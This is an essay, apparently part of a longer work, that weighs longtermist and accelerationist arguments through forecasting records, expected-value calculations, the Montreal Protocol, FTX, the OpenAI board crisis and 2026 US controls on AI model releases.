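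Chaos doesn't rule out active control. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, repeated adjustments can keep a chaotic system close to a chosen path, as long as someone keeps measuring its state. Chaos is therefore a strong objection to a detailed plan that nobody revises, but a weaker one to a government that changes interest rates every few weeks.

Averages are less useful for predicting the distant future than for predicting the weather. Meteorologists have records of hundreds of Julys, but there has been only one industrial civilisation, and how it works keeps changing. A government that passes a law may not know what the law will change about how that civilisation works, or by how much.

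### Cluelessness

Philosophers call a version of this problem cluelessness. It applies to individuals as well as planners, and it means having no good grounds for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes a story that James Lenman used to illustrate it in 2000. A century before the birth of Jesus, a bandit in what is now southern Germany kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. If she was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, sparing her helped to cause the Holocaust.

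Lenman argued against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* sets out his argument. Most important acts affect who will be born, so their foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total. If only actual consequences matter, it is nearly impossible to know whether even Hitler acted wrongly. Since he obviously did, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false. One reply in the notes is that a life doesn't become less valuable because other lives, which nobody can foresee, are also at stake.

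In *Cluelessness*, Greaves develops this reply by separating what an act will actually do from what a person can reasonably expect it to do. Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. They both delay other people by a few seconds, some of those people conceive different children as a result, and the effects spread for thousands of years. These effects are unlikely to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm, the total will typically be around 100 units from zero, because the typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects.

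But nobody has reason to think that helping the old lady is more likely to produce a dictator in the twenty-second century than leaving her on the kerb. The two possibilities have equal probabilities, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the benefit to the old lady decides the matter. Lenman objected that the principle of treating possibilities as equally likely leads to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give red a probability of one half (red or not red) or a much lower one (red, blue, green and so on). Greaves accepts that the principle fails in some cases but points out that medical statistics relies on a form of it. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that no special principle is needed, because Lenman has given no reason against helping that could compete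 with the obvious reason in favour.

Greaves thinks other cases are much harder, such as the mosquito nets that effective altruists buy. A net may save a child who grows up to have children of her own, but parents who expect their children to survive may also have fewer of them. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population would be good. Foreign money for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. Unlike in the case of the imaginary dictator, these considerations don't come in matching pairs, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

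She suggests that a reasonable person in this position might hold a set of probabilities instead of one. Suppose the nets do 1 unit of direct good, and reasonable estimates of their later effects run from −3 to +3. The total then lies between −2 and +4. Under one rule she considers, an act is permissible unless some alternative does better on every estimate in the set. Buying the nets and not buying them would then both be permissible.

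Business decisions have the same kinds of unknown effects. A company that makes cheaper fertiliser also changes how many people are born and how they vote. Investors who only want a profit can ignore these effects, but someone who claims that markets are best for civilisation can't.

Shiller argues that most of our acts matter less to the future than Lenman feared, provided that some events are truly random. He compares history to shuffling a deck of cards. Putting the three of diamonds on top before a fair shuffle doesn't change the chance of drawing it afterwards. In the same way, somebody like Hitler may have been about as likely to appear in the twentieth century whatever the bandit in Lenman's example did. This gives us less reason to worry about the distant effects of everyday acts, but the same randomness would also wipe out the effects of most deliberate attempts to improve the future.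 An act could still have a lasting effect if it permanently ruled out some outcome, like removing a card from the deck.

### How long a difference lasts

Longtermists look for acts of that kind, and preventing extinction is the clearest example. A simple formula gives the value of trying:

value ≈ Δp × v / r

Here Δp is how much the act raises the chance of a lasting good state, v is what that state is worth each year, and r is the probability each year that something wipes out the difference the act made. That difference has a (1 − r)^t chance of surviving t years, and adding these chances up over all future years gives an average duration of 1/r years. This is 1,000 years if r is 0.1%, and ten years if r is 10%.

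Suppose a project raises the chance of a good state by one in a million, and the state is worth 10 billion years of healthy life each year. If r is 0.1%, the project is worth 10 million healthy years. If r is 10%, it is worth 100,000. Suppose also that the project costs $100 million, and that the best health charities could produce 1 million healthy years with the same money. The project is then worth more than donating to the charities only if r is below 1%.

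An improvement can fail to make a lasting difference in two ways. It may end, as when a later government repeals a reform, or it may only bring forward something that would have happened anyway, as when another country would have made the same reform a few years later. Most improvements can fail in either way. Human extinction is different because it is very hard to reverse.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney tests this reasoning with figures chosen to be unfavourable to longtermism. He compares spending $1 million on a public health programme, which produces 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on research to prevent extinction, which gets credit only for benefits more than 1,000 years from now. He supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for those 1,000 years, it would raise the chance of surviving them by one percentage point. A million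 dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance of survival (Δp) by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

If people stay on Earth and live about as well as they do today, the research is the better choice only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million a year. The difference would have to last more than 80 million years on average, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding. But if Δp is one in ten billion and the future solar system supports a hundred times as much welfare, the research is the better choice whenever r is below 0.6% a year. That threshold is about 500,000 times higher than the first, and there is little evidence to choose between the two sets of assumptions.

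The longtermist case would be much stronger if people settled other stars, because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, making later years worth far more than early ones. Even with his pessimistic Δp, the research would then be the better choice if r is below about 0.0135% a year.

Tarsney argues that when we don't know r, we should average over its possible values. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is as low as one in a million a year. Those odds alone make the research worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. Nearly all of that value depends on a one-in-a-million scenario, and also on the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance that the money makes any difference. He concludes that the longtermist case survives if people are willing to base their choices on tiny probabilities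 of enormous benefits, and that it is reasonable to be uneasy about doing so.

Torenberg gives an example of what such willingness can lead to. Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried about a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing the one we have. Bankman-Fried said he would take the bet and keep taking it. After ten rounds, the expected number of Earths is about 1.2, but the chance that any are left is about 0.1%.

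### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad noticed that this kind of calculation poses a particular problem for people who think extinction is likely. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022) he starts with a world where the risk is the same in every century. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity can expect about five centuries of value. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so the gain is 0.1 × 5, or half a century of value. If the risk is 2%, humanity can expect about 50 centuries of value, but halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by only one point, so the gain is the same.

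The risk cancels out because it appears in both Δp and r. Even eliminating all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of life. That may be a great deal, but it is not the astronomical figure longtermists often cite, and other good causes could compete with it. For an even chance of lasting a million years, humanity would also have to keep the average risk below about 0.007% per century.

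Longtermists can avoid the conclusion by assuming that we live in a "time of perils", with high risk now and very low risk later. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% per century afterwards, halving today's risk is worth about 100 centuries. Thorstad asks why anyone should expect the risk to fall so steeply. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids but much less against engineered diseases or hostile AI, and new technologies may bring new dangers.

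His argument is a good reason to distrust the largest numbers. But a longtermist doesn't need to be confident that the risk will fall. A 1% chance of the safe future just described is worth about one century, twice the gain in Thorstad's constant-risk world. The case again depends on an unlikely scenario, though 1% is far larger than the probabilities in Tarsney's calculation.

### How well people forecast

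All these calculations need probabilities, and people's record of estimating them is mixed. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed fundamentally about where it was heading. Tetlock spent the next two decades collecting experts' predictions and checking them. He later wrote that their accuracy had declined towards chance by five years out. Tarsney thinks this reading may be too gloomy, because the forecasts were still significantly better than chance.

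In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock and three colleagues asked experts to predict slow-moving events up to 25 years ahead, and they reported the results in 2023. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. How far ahead anyone can forecast therefore depends on the subject. Nobody has a comparable set of forecasts over a century or more, so the range that matters most to longtermists is almost untested.

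The best source of estimates for extinction itself is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions). Over four months, they made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% for AI experts and about 0.4% for superforecasters. The discussions barely narrowed these gaps.

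A gap of that size could change which projects a foundation funds, and the foundation can't wait to find out which forecast is right. The early results don't favour the superforecasters, who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Nearly everyone has made the same mistake since. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions about AI, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI researchers had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve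 a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

Some forecasts have been accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were about 13 percentage points too low on a test of everyday computer tasks and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. The underestimates concern what AI can do and when, not whether it will do harm, but they count against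 any plan, by a regulator or a company, that assumes plenty of time to prepare.

AI may improve forecasting. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a tournament in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. But planners need to know what would happen if they adopted a policy, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that predicting this is a separate skill. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did much worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

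Researchers at the institute are now using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test whether AI can predict causes and effects. They can reload an old game, change one thing and replay it to see what difference that makes. Nobody can do this with real history, which is a large part of why long-range planning is hard to improve. AI forecasters, like human ones, are poor at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

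### The accelerationists' own forecast

The founders of e/acc also make long-range predictions. They expect competition to produce larger and smarter civilisations, conscious minds to prevail over unconscious ones, and life to spread beyond the solar system. It is hard to see how they can foresee these results of acceleration if societies are too chaotic for anyone to predict what a regulation will do.

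Effective accelerationists could answer that they are predicting averages, like someone who says that July will be warmer than January. The distinction is reasonable, but longtermists can use it too. The claim that a world with fewer nuclear weapons is less likely to have a nuclear war is also about averages, and it has more evidence behind it than the claim that competition will favour conscious minds.

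A stronger argument for markets is that they don't need long-range forecasts, because firms try things and drop what fails. This works when people notice a failure and are still around to correct it, so it doesn't cover irreversible mistakes. It also supports experimenting without showing that anyone should experiment faster. If nobody can tell whether a restriction on AI will improve the year 2500, nobody can tell whether lifting it will. The *Notes* describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process", which is close to an admission of this.

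If no one can predict the distant future, accelerationists can appeal only to the benefits they can foresee, such as new medicines arriving a few years sooner. Those benefits are real and may be very large. But accelerationists would then have to weigh them against the foreseeable harms over the same period, which is the kind of comparison effective altruists make.

### Growth as a rule of thumb

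Some people who accept that the future is hard to predict have looked for rules that work anyway. Cowen's rule is to maximise sustainable economic growth. He reasons that most policies have small effects that get lost among other effects, but that a change in the growth rate compounds until it is too large to miss. In *Stubborn Attachments* he calculates that if the American economy had grown by one percentage point less each year between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans. Richer countries have also tended to be healthier and better educated, so a planner can support growth without knowing how people will want to use the money.

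The rule requires less foresight than a plan for the year 2500, but it still requires some, because growth has to be "sustainable" and someone must judge whether a technology that raises growth today might cause a collapse later. Growth also can't compound forever. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 10⁷⁰ times its present size in a little over 8,000 years, which is more than one of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy.

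If growth eventually reaches a limit, growing faster now brings that limit sooner but doesn't raise it. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for a utilitarian who expects civilisation to last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years. Growth matters much more by comparison to someone who expects civilisation to last only a few more centuries. Cowen and the longtermists therefore disagree largely about the value of r.

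### Keeping options open

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill advises doing things that look good on many views, building up options and learning more. He especially wants to avoid lock-in, in which one set of values or institutions becomes so entrenched that later generations can't change it. A world government might cause lock-in, and so might a dictator whose AI systems never age or change their goals.

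A small example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a society can adopt one of two permanent constitutions. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth nothing. The favourite has a 60% chance of being right, so choosing it now is worth 60 on average. Waiting a generation reduces the value of either outcome by 10. Waiting is therefore worth 90 if the society is certain to discover the right answer in that time, but only 50 if it learns nothing. Waiting is better if the chance of discovering the answer is more than 25%.

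Accelerationists would probably agree with much of this, since they also want variety and dislike permanent arrangements. But the 10 in the example may stand for people who die before a cure arrives. Keeping one option open can also close another. A country that delays a technology to study it may lose the chance to influence how others use it.

Ord goes further in *The Precipice* (2020), proposing that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction to a very low level and then spend a long time, perhaps many centuries, working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. He calls this the long reflection. It requires very little forecasting today, because people who know more would make the big decisions later. The economist Robin Hanson has attacked the idea, arguing that only a powerful world government could stop everyone from pressing ahead in the meantime,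 and that such a government might never give up its power. Ord doesn't propose a world government, but he leaves open how else people could keep rivals from settling the question by force or by acting first.

In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published *Better Futures*, a series of essays led by MacAskill, which argues that longtermists have concentrated too much on survival. The series treats the value of the future as the chance of surviving multiplied by how good the future is if we do. If the chance of survival is 80% and the future would reach only 10% of its potential, the overall value is 8%. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while making a surviving civilisation as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

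The arithmetic is right, but it compares solving each problem completely, and nobody knows how much progress a given amount of money would buy on either. People also agree far more that extinction is bad than on what an ideal civilisation would be like. A programme to bring about the best possible future is therefore closer to what accelerationists fear than a programme to prevent the worst. The series' practical suggestions are more modest, and include stopping small groups from using AI to seize power and working out early who may claim resources in space. Both would leave most decisions to later generations.

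### The Montreal Protocol

One attempt to protect the distant future has largely worked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed in Montreal to limit CFCs, and every country has since joined the treaty.

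Negotiators tightened the Montreal Protocol in stages. The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Scientists and engineers reviewed the evidence every few years, and as signs of ozone damage grew and substitutes improved, governments brought in a complete ban for rich countries from 1996. A fund helped poorer countries to switch. When monitoring stations detected an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC in 2018, researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Companies chose their own substitutes, so officials didn't need the dispersed knowledge that planners of whole economies lack.

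A 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. In 2009 a group led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065. The group assumed that countries would keep increasing their use of CFCs for decades, though some would surely have cut back without a treaty. Even so, the treaty almost certainly prevented a great deal of harm to people who had not been born when governments signed it.

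The Montreal Protocol had side effects that its negotiators failed to deal with at the time. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the treaty in 2016 to phase those down. The conditions were also unusually favourable. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, affordable substitutes became available within a few years, and scientists could measure the damage while there was still time to stop it.

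## Concentrated power and the correction of mistakes

Governments could tighten the Montreal Protocol because scientists outside their control kept measuring the ozone layer and publishing what they found. Accelerationists doubt that powerful people usually accept correction so readily, and they think rivals are the most dependable check on them.

### Rivalry as a safeguard

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* warns that hierarchies fail when their leaders are corrupt or misinformed. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon explained this with a comparison from quantum computing. Stray radiation easily upsets a single quantum bit, so engineers spread each piece of information over many bits to limit the harm from a fault in one place. People are unreliable too, Verdon said, because they "can get corrupted, they can get bought out". If a few people control many organisations, anyone who corrupts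 those few also corrupts the organisations they control.

Verdon prefers an "adversarial equilibrium", in which no rival becomes strong enough to ignore the others. He doesn't object to hierarchy itself. A company of 10,000 people works better when each manager supervises a few others than when everyone reports to the chief executive, and he thought even an AI chief executive would struggle to manage that many people directly.

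The idea is much older than e/acc. James Madison, defending the proposed American constitution in 1788, wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". But he was describing branches of government with powers fixed by law, and he didn't expect the balance to arise on its own.

China's Great Leap Forward shows how badly a hierarchy can fail. In 1958 local officials afraid to disappoint Mao Zedong reported enormous harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain when the true figure was about 200 million. It then took grain from the villages as if the reports were accurate. Estimates of the deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to 45 million. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that India had suffered no comparable famine since independence, and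 he credited its elections and free press. Rivalry among political parties and newspapers, rather than among firms, probably saved lives in India.

Adding decision-makers helps only under certain conditions. Suppose three officials each make the wrong choice 10% of the time and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time. Quantum computers have a similar threshold. Verdon told Fridman that adding poor-quality bits creates more errors than it removes. The advantage of having three officials also disappears if they all rely on the same false report.

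### FTX and the 51% gamble

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019 and said he wanted to get rich so he could give the money away. By 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, he was the biggest single source of funds committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. FTX had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend billions of dollars of customers' deposits on risky investments, political donations and property in the Bahamas, while customers believed the exchange was holding their money.

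In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. The head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that his company would sell its holdings of the token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days after the article appeared, with about $8 billion missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

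The collapse partly supports Verdon. Professional investors had valued FTX at $32 billion in January 2022 without discovering the fraud, while a journalist and a competitor brought the company down in little more than a week. This didn't require the competitor to be virtuous, since Changpeng Zhao, the head of Binance, later pleaded guilty to breaking American money-laundering law. But the journalist and Binance acted only after Alameda had spent the money, and it took courts to punish the fraud and repay the victims. Most customers eventually recovered the dollar value of their deposits with interest, partly because a stake in Anthropic that FTX had bought for $500 million had more than doubled in value.

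Bankman-Fried had been open about his attitude to risk. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), he agreed that he was a "fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", meaning that he wanted to maximise total happiness, as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had proposed. In the same interview, he said he would keep taking the 51% bet on a second Earth. After the sentencing, Cowen's post *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024) set this exchange beside Kaplan's description of a man "willing to flip a coin" over life on Earth.

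The arithmetic of the repeated bet is

expected number of worlds after n rounds = (0.51 × 2)ⁿ = 1.02ⁿ

chance that anything is left = 0.51ⁿ

After ten rounds the expected value is 1.22 worlds, all of it from the roughly one case in 840 in which there are 1,024 worlds. If the player never stops, the expected value grows without limit while destruction becomes practically certain.

Gamblers avoid this by betting only part of what they have. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out the share that makes a fortune grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet with a probability p of winning, it is 2p − 1, or 2% when p is 51%. Someone who stakes 2% each time can survive a long losing streak. Nobody can stake 2% of the Earth's existence, so by Kelly's rule the right answer to Cowen's question was to refuse the bet.

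Bankman-Fried argued for taking more risk than the Kelly criterion advises. He reasoned that a second billion dollars adds little to a billionaire's own comfort but might save nearly as many lives as the first, so an altruist should care less than a selfish person about losing a fortune. This is reasonable for a small donor to a large cause, whose losses hardly change the total, but it is a poor argument for the main donor to a small cause and a worse one for someone whose bet puts a planet at risk. *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, an essay by Sarah Constantin, warns against the opposite mistake of giving up calculated risks and probabilities. Expected value is still a sensible guide when a person makes many separate bets and could recover from losing them.

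The bet also doesn't explain the crime. As Kaplan said, the money was not Bankman-Fried's to use. Counting the customers' losses and the damage to every charity that relied on him would have made the bet look much less attractive. An effective altruist who follows MacAskill's rule against violating rights would not have weighed the bet at all. One donor's fraud doesn't show that effective altruists are insincere about that rule, or that mosquito nets don't work.

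The collapse of FTX shows that the effective altruism movement was bad at checking its benefactors. 80,000 Hours had presented Sam Bankman-Fried as a model of an ambitious, high-impact career, and withdrew its endorsement only after the collapse. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues had warned several EA leaders about him years earlier. The movement had few large funders, which gave it strong reasons to think well of him.

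### The OpenAI board

A year after FTX collapsed, EA was at the centre of a second crisis. OpenAI was controlled by a non-profit board whose duty was to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to EA. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to join him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

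Verdon told Fridman a few weeks later that "we almost lost OpenAI to this ideology". He saw the episode as a perfect example of a system that isn't fault-tolerant, because a handful of directors could bring a leading company close to collapse.

But the board was also supposed to guard against faults in the chief executive. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the directors, who learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, this was the failure that the *Notes* describe, in which accurate information doesn't reach the top. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI's new board concluded that trust had broken down, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the old board had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary, but the finding counts against the popular story that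 effective altruists tried to shut the company down to stop AI.

Competition protected OpenAI from its board because the staff could work elsewhere. It would have protected Altman just as well if he had been dangerous. Many employees also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation. Torenberg notes that the episode made Altman look like an e/acc hero, which was odd because e/acc supporters had accused him of wanting regulation that would protect OpenAI from competitors.

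### Effective altruists inside AI companies

More broadly, Verdon charges that EA became "the perfect cover to acquire tons of power". He says it began as a healthy community of engineers and intellectuals, then set up organisations, directed large sums of money and gained influence over governments and AI companies. He adds that power sometimes corrupts people over time.

Effective altruism does have influence at AI companies. Forlini reports that many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the foundation to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. A trust independent of Anthropic's investors can also choose a majority of the company's directors. The trust's five founding members in 2023 included Zachary Robinson, who now heads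 the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Kanika Bahl, who runs Evidence Action.

"Cover" implies that the altruism was a pretext, and there is much less evidence for that. Robinson told AFP that for many years global health and development had received much more of the movement's money than AI had, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). People who only wanted power would be unlikely to have spent so much on malaria. The movement also has no leader. By Verdon's own reasoning, this should make it harder to corrupt, because nobody can take it over by persuading one person, but it also means that no one can answer for the movement when its members do harm.

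Some critics now think EA is too friendly to the AI industry. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that EA has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expects Anthropic's stock-market listing to bring EA billions of dollars from people who became rich at the company. The writer Venkatesh Rao (2026), who has had friends in these circles for almost 20 years, is less hostile, but says in *EA Safety* that they have become too consequential to ignore.

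A safety group that relies on donations from a company's shareholders has a conflict of interest, because a damaging report about the company could make its donors poorer. Even honest staff might choose gentler questions. The usual remedies are the ones auditors use, such as disclosing who pays and limiting how much may come from any one source. They would work better if AI safety had more funders with no stake in AI.

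### Mistakes that nobody survives

Trial and error depends on people being around after a crisis to learn from it, as FTX's customers and OpenAI's employees were. Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of a serious accident. If society is safe as long as one laboratory avoids an accident, disaster is almost impossible. But if a single accident can destroy everyone, the risk of disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

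Nick Bostrom examined the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. No one has drawn one yet, but people haven't been careful to avoid it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology. Nuclear weapons happen to need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could make one by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass.

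Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things nearly everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and at least a few people are willing to cause mass destruction. He doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true.

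If it is true, policing would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a million people could build the weapon and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that somebody uses it is about 63% a year. Police who stop 99.9% of attempts would cut this to 0.1% a year, which still adds up to nearly 10% over a century.

Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, computers watch for suspicious behaviour and officers intervene. He calculated that if this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. To be effective, it would also need something close to world government, since one country that refused to take part could shelter people building dangerous technology.

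This is the future that Verdon fears most. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that no amount of central control would ever be enough, because someone could always ask for more surveillance to raise safety from 99.99% to 99.999%. The example of the weapon supports this. So far, tyrannies have eventually ended because tyrants die, successors disagree and neighbouring countries show people that life could be better, but a world government would have no neighbours. Verdon remarked that "a king that would never die" would be a problem, and a loyal AI police force could bring a world government fairly close to that. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. Longtermists have as much reason to worry about such a government as about extinction, since both could be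 permanent.

The danger of extinction has to be weighed against the danger of permanent tyranny. If global policing cut the risk of extinction from 0.3% to 0.1% a year but added a 0.2% yearly risk of permanent tyranny, the total risk of an irreversible disaster would not change. The case for policing would then depend on whether extinction is worse than tyranny.

Narrower controls can sometimes avoid this choice. Governments guard enriched uranium without watching everyone who has studied physics, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for the genes of dangerous viruses. Bostrom described a global panopticon as a thought experiment and listed its dangers, though Verdon said that advocates of AI safety had proposed one. Most AI rules that effective altruists support apply to a few companies and data centres. Still, narrow controls work only while a dangerous technology needs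 something scarce, and that thing may become easier to get.

### Do markets disperse power?

If Andreessen were right that markets prevent monopolies, accelerationists could rely on competition to prevent dangerous concentrations of power. The history of Standard Oil partly supports him. The company refined about 90% of America's oil in the 1880s, and rivals had already cut its share to around 65% by 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up. But after about 30 years, it still had most of the market.

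No company currently has a monopoly on AI. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also building advanced models. New firms enter the market, often because experienced staff leave to start them, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. In 2023 Verdon could list five or six serious competitors and said this meant nobody had "to trust any one party too much".

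Even fewer companies operate further down the supply chain, as he acknowledged. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Verdon called this a point of failure and is trying to build a different kind of chip. Removing the bottleneck would reduce the danger of concentrated power, but it would also make it harder to monitor powerful AI without monitoring everyone.

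An adversarial equilibrium also needs rivals of similar strength, which is why Verdon wants openly available models to stay close behind the leaders. A company three months ahead of its competitors is not much of a threat if progress is slow. If AI took over most AI research and made progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Whether competition can keep power dispersed therefore depends partly on how quickly AI speeds up its own development. Verdon expected steady exponential growth rather than a sudden leap, but the case for relying on competition shouldn't rest on that forecast alone.

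Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* argues that e/acc would let a few technology magnates determine everyone's future. The essay calls the movement fascist, which is hard to reconcile with Verdon's defence of free speech and his fear of cartels. But he told Fridman that he favoured billionaires, and compared their fortunes to votes earned by investing well. Some of those fortunes came from luck, and this kind of voting gives one person as much say as millions of others, so it disperses power better among the rich than among everyone else.

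### Washington's control over AI models

In 2023 Verdon worried most that the leading companies and the government would form a "government backed AI cartel". He wanted a "separation of AI and state". In 2026 the United States moved away from such a separation, under an administration hostile to EA.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article, examines the "voluntary framework" it called for, which would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Brennan Center (2026) describes the decision as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. The controls made both models unavailable to the public until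 1 July.

At the government's request, OpenAI then launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, and it waited until July for permission to release the model more widely. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the result a de facto licensing system. By October the administration still had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

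Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the order the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after the release, without formal tests or an agreed threshold for danger. It apparently acted because Amazon had reported that users could get around the model's safeguards. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration quoted by PYMNTS, blamed officials for dismissing the risks and hiring too few experts, which left an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Just Security describes the order as part of a wider pattern of ruling by executive discretion and through alliances with business leaders.

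Such discretion is dangerous whether or not Mythos was safe. Conner, whose think tank often criticizes Trump, accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But he points out that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company's model to help a competitor in which his family had invested. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, with public disclosure and a right to challenge the restrictions in court.

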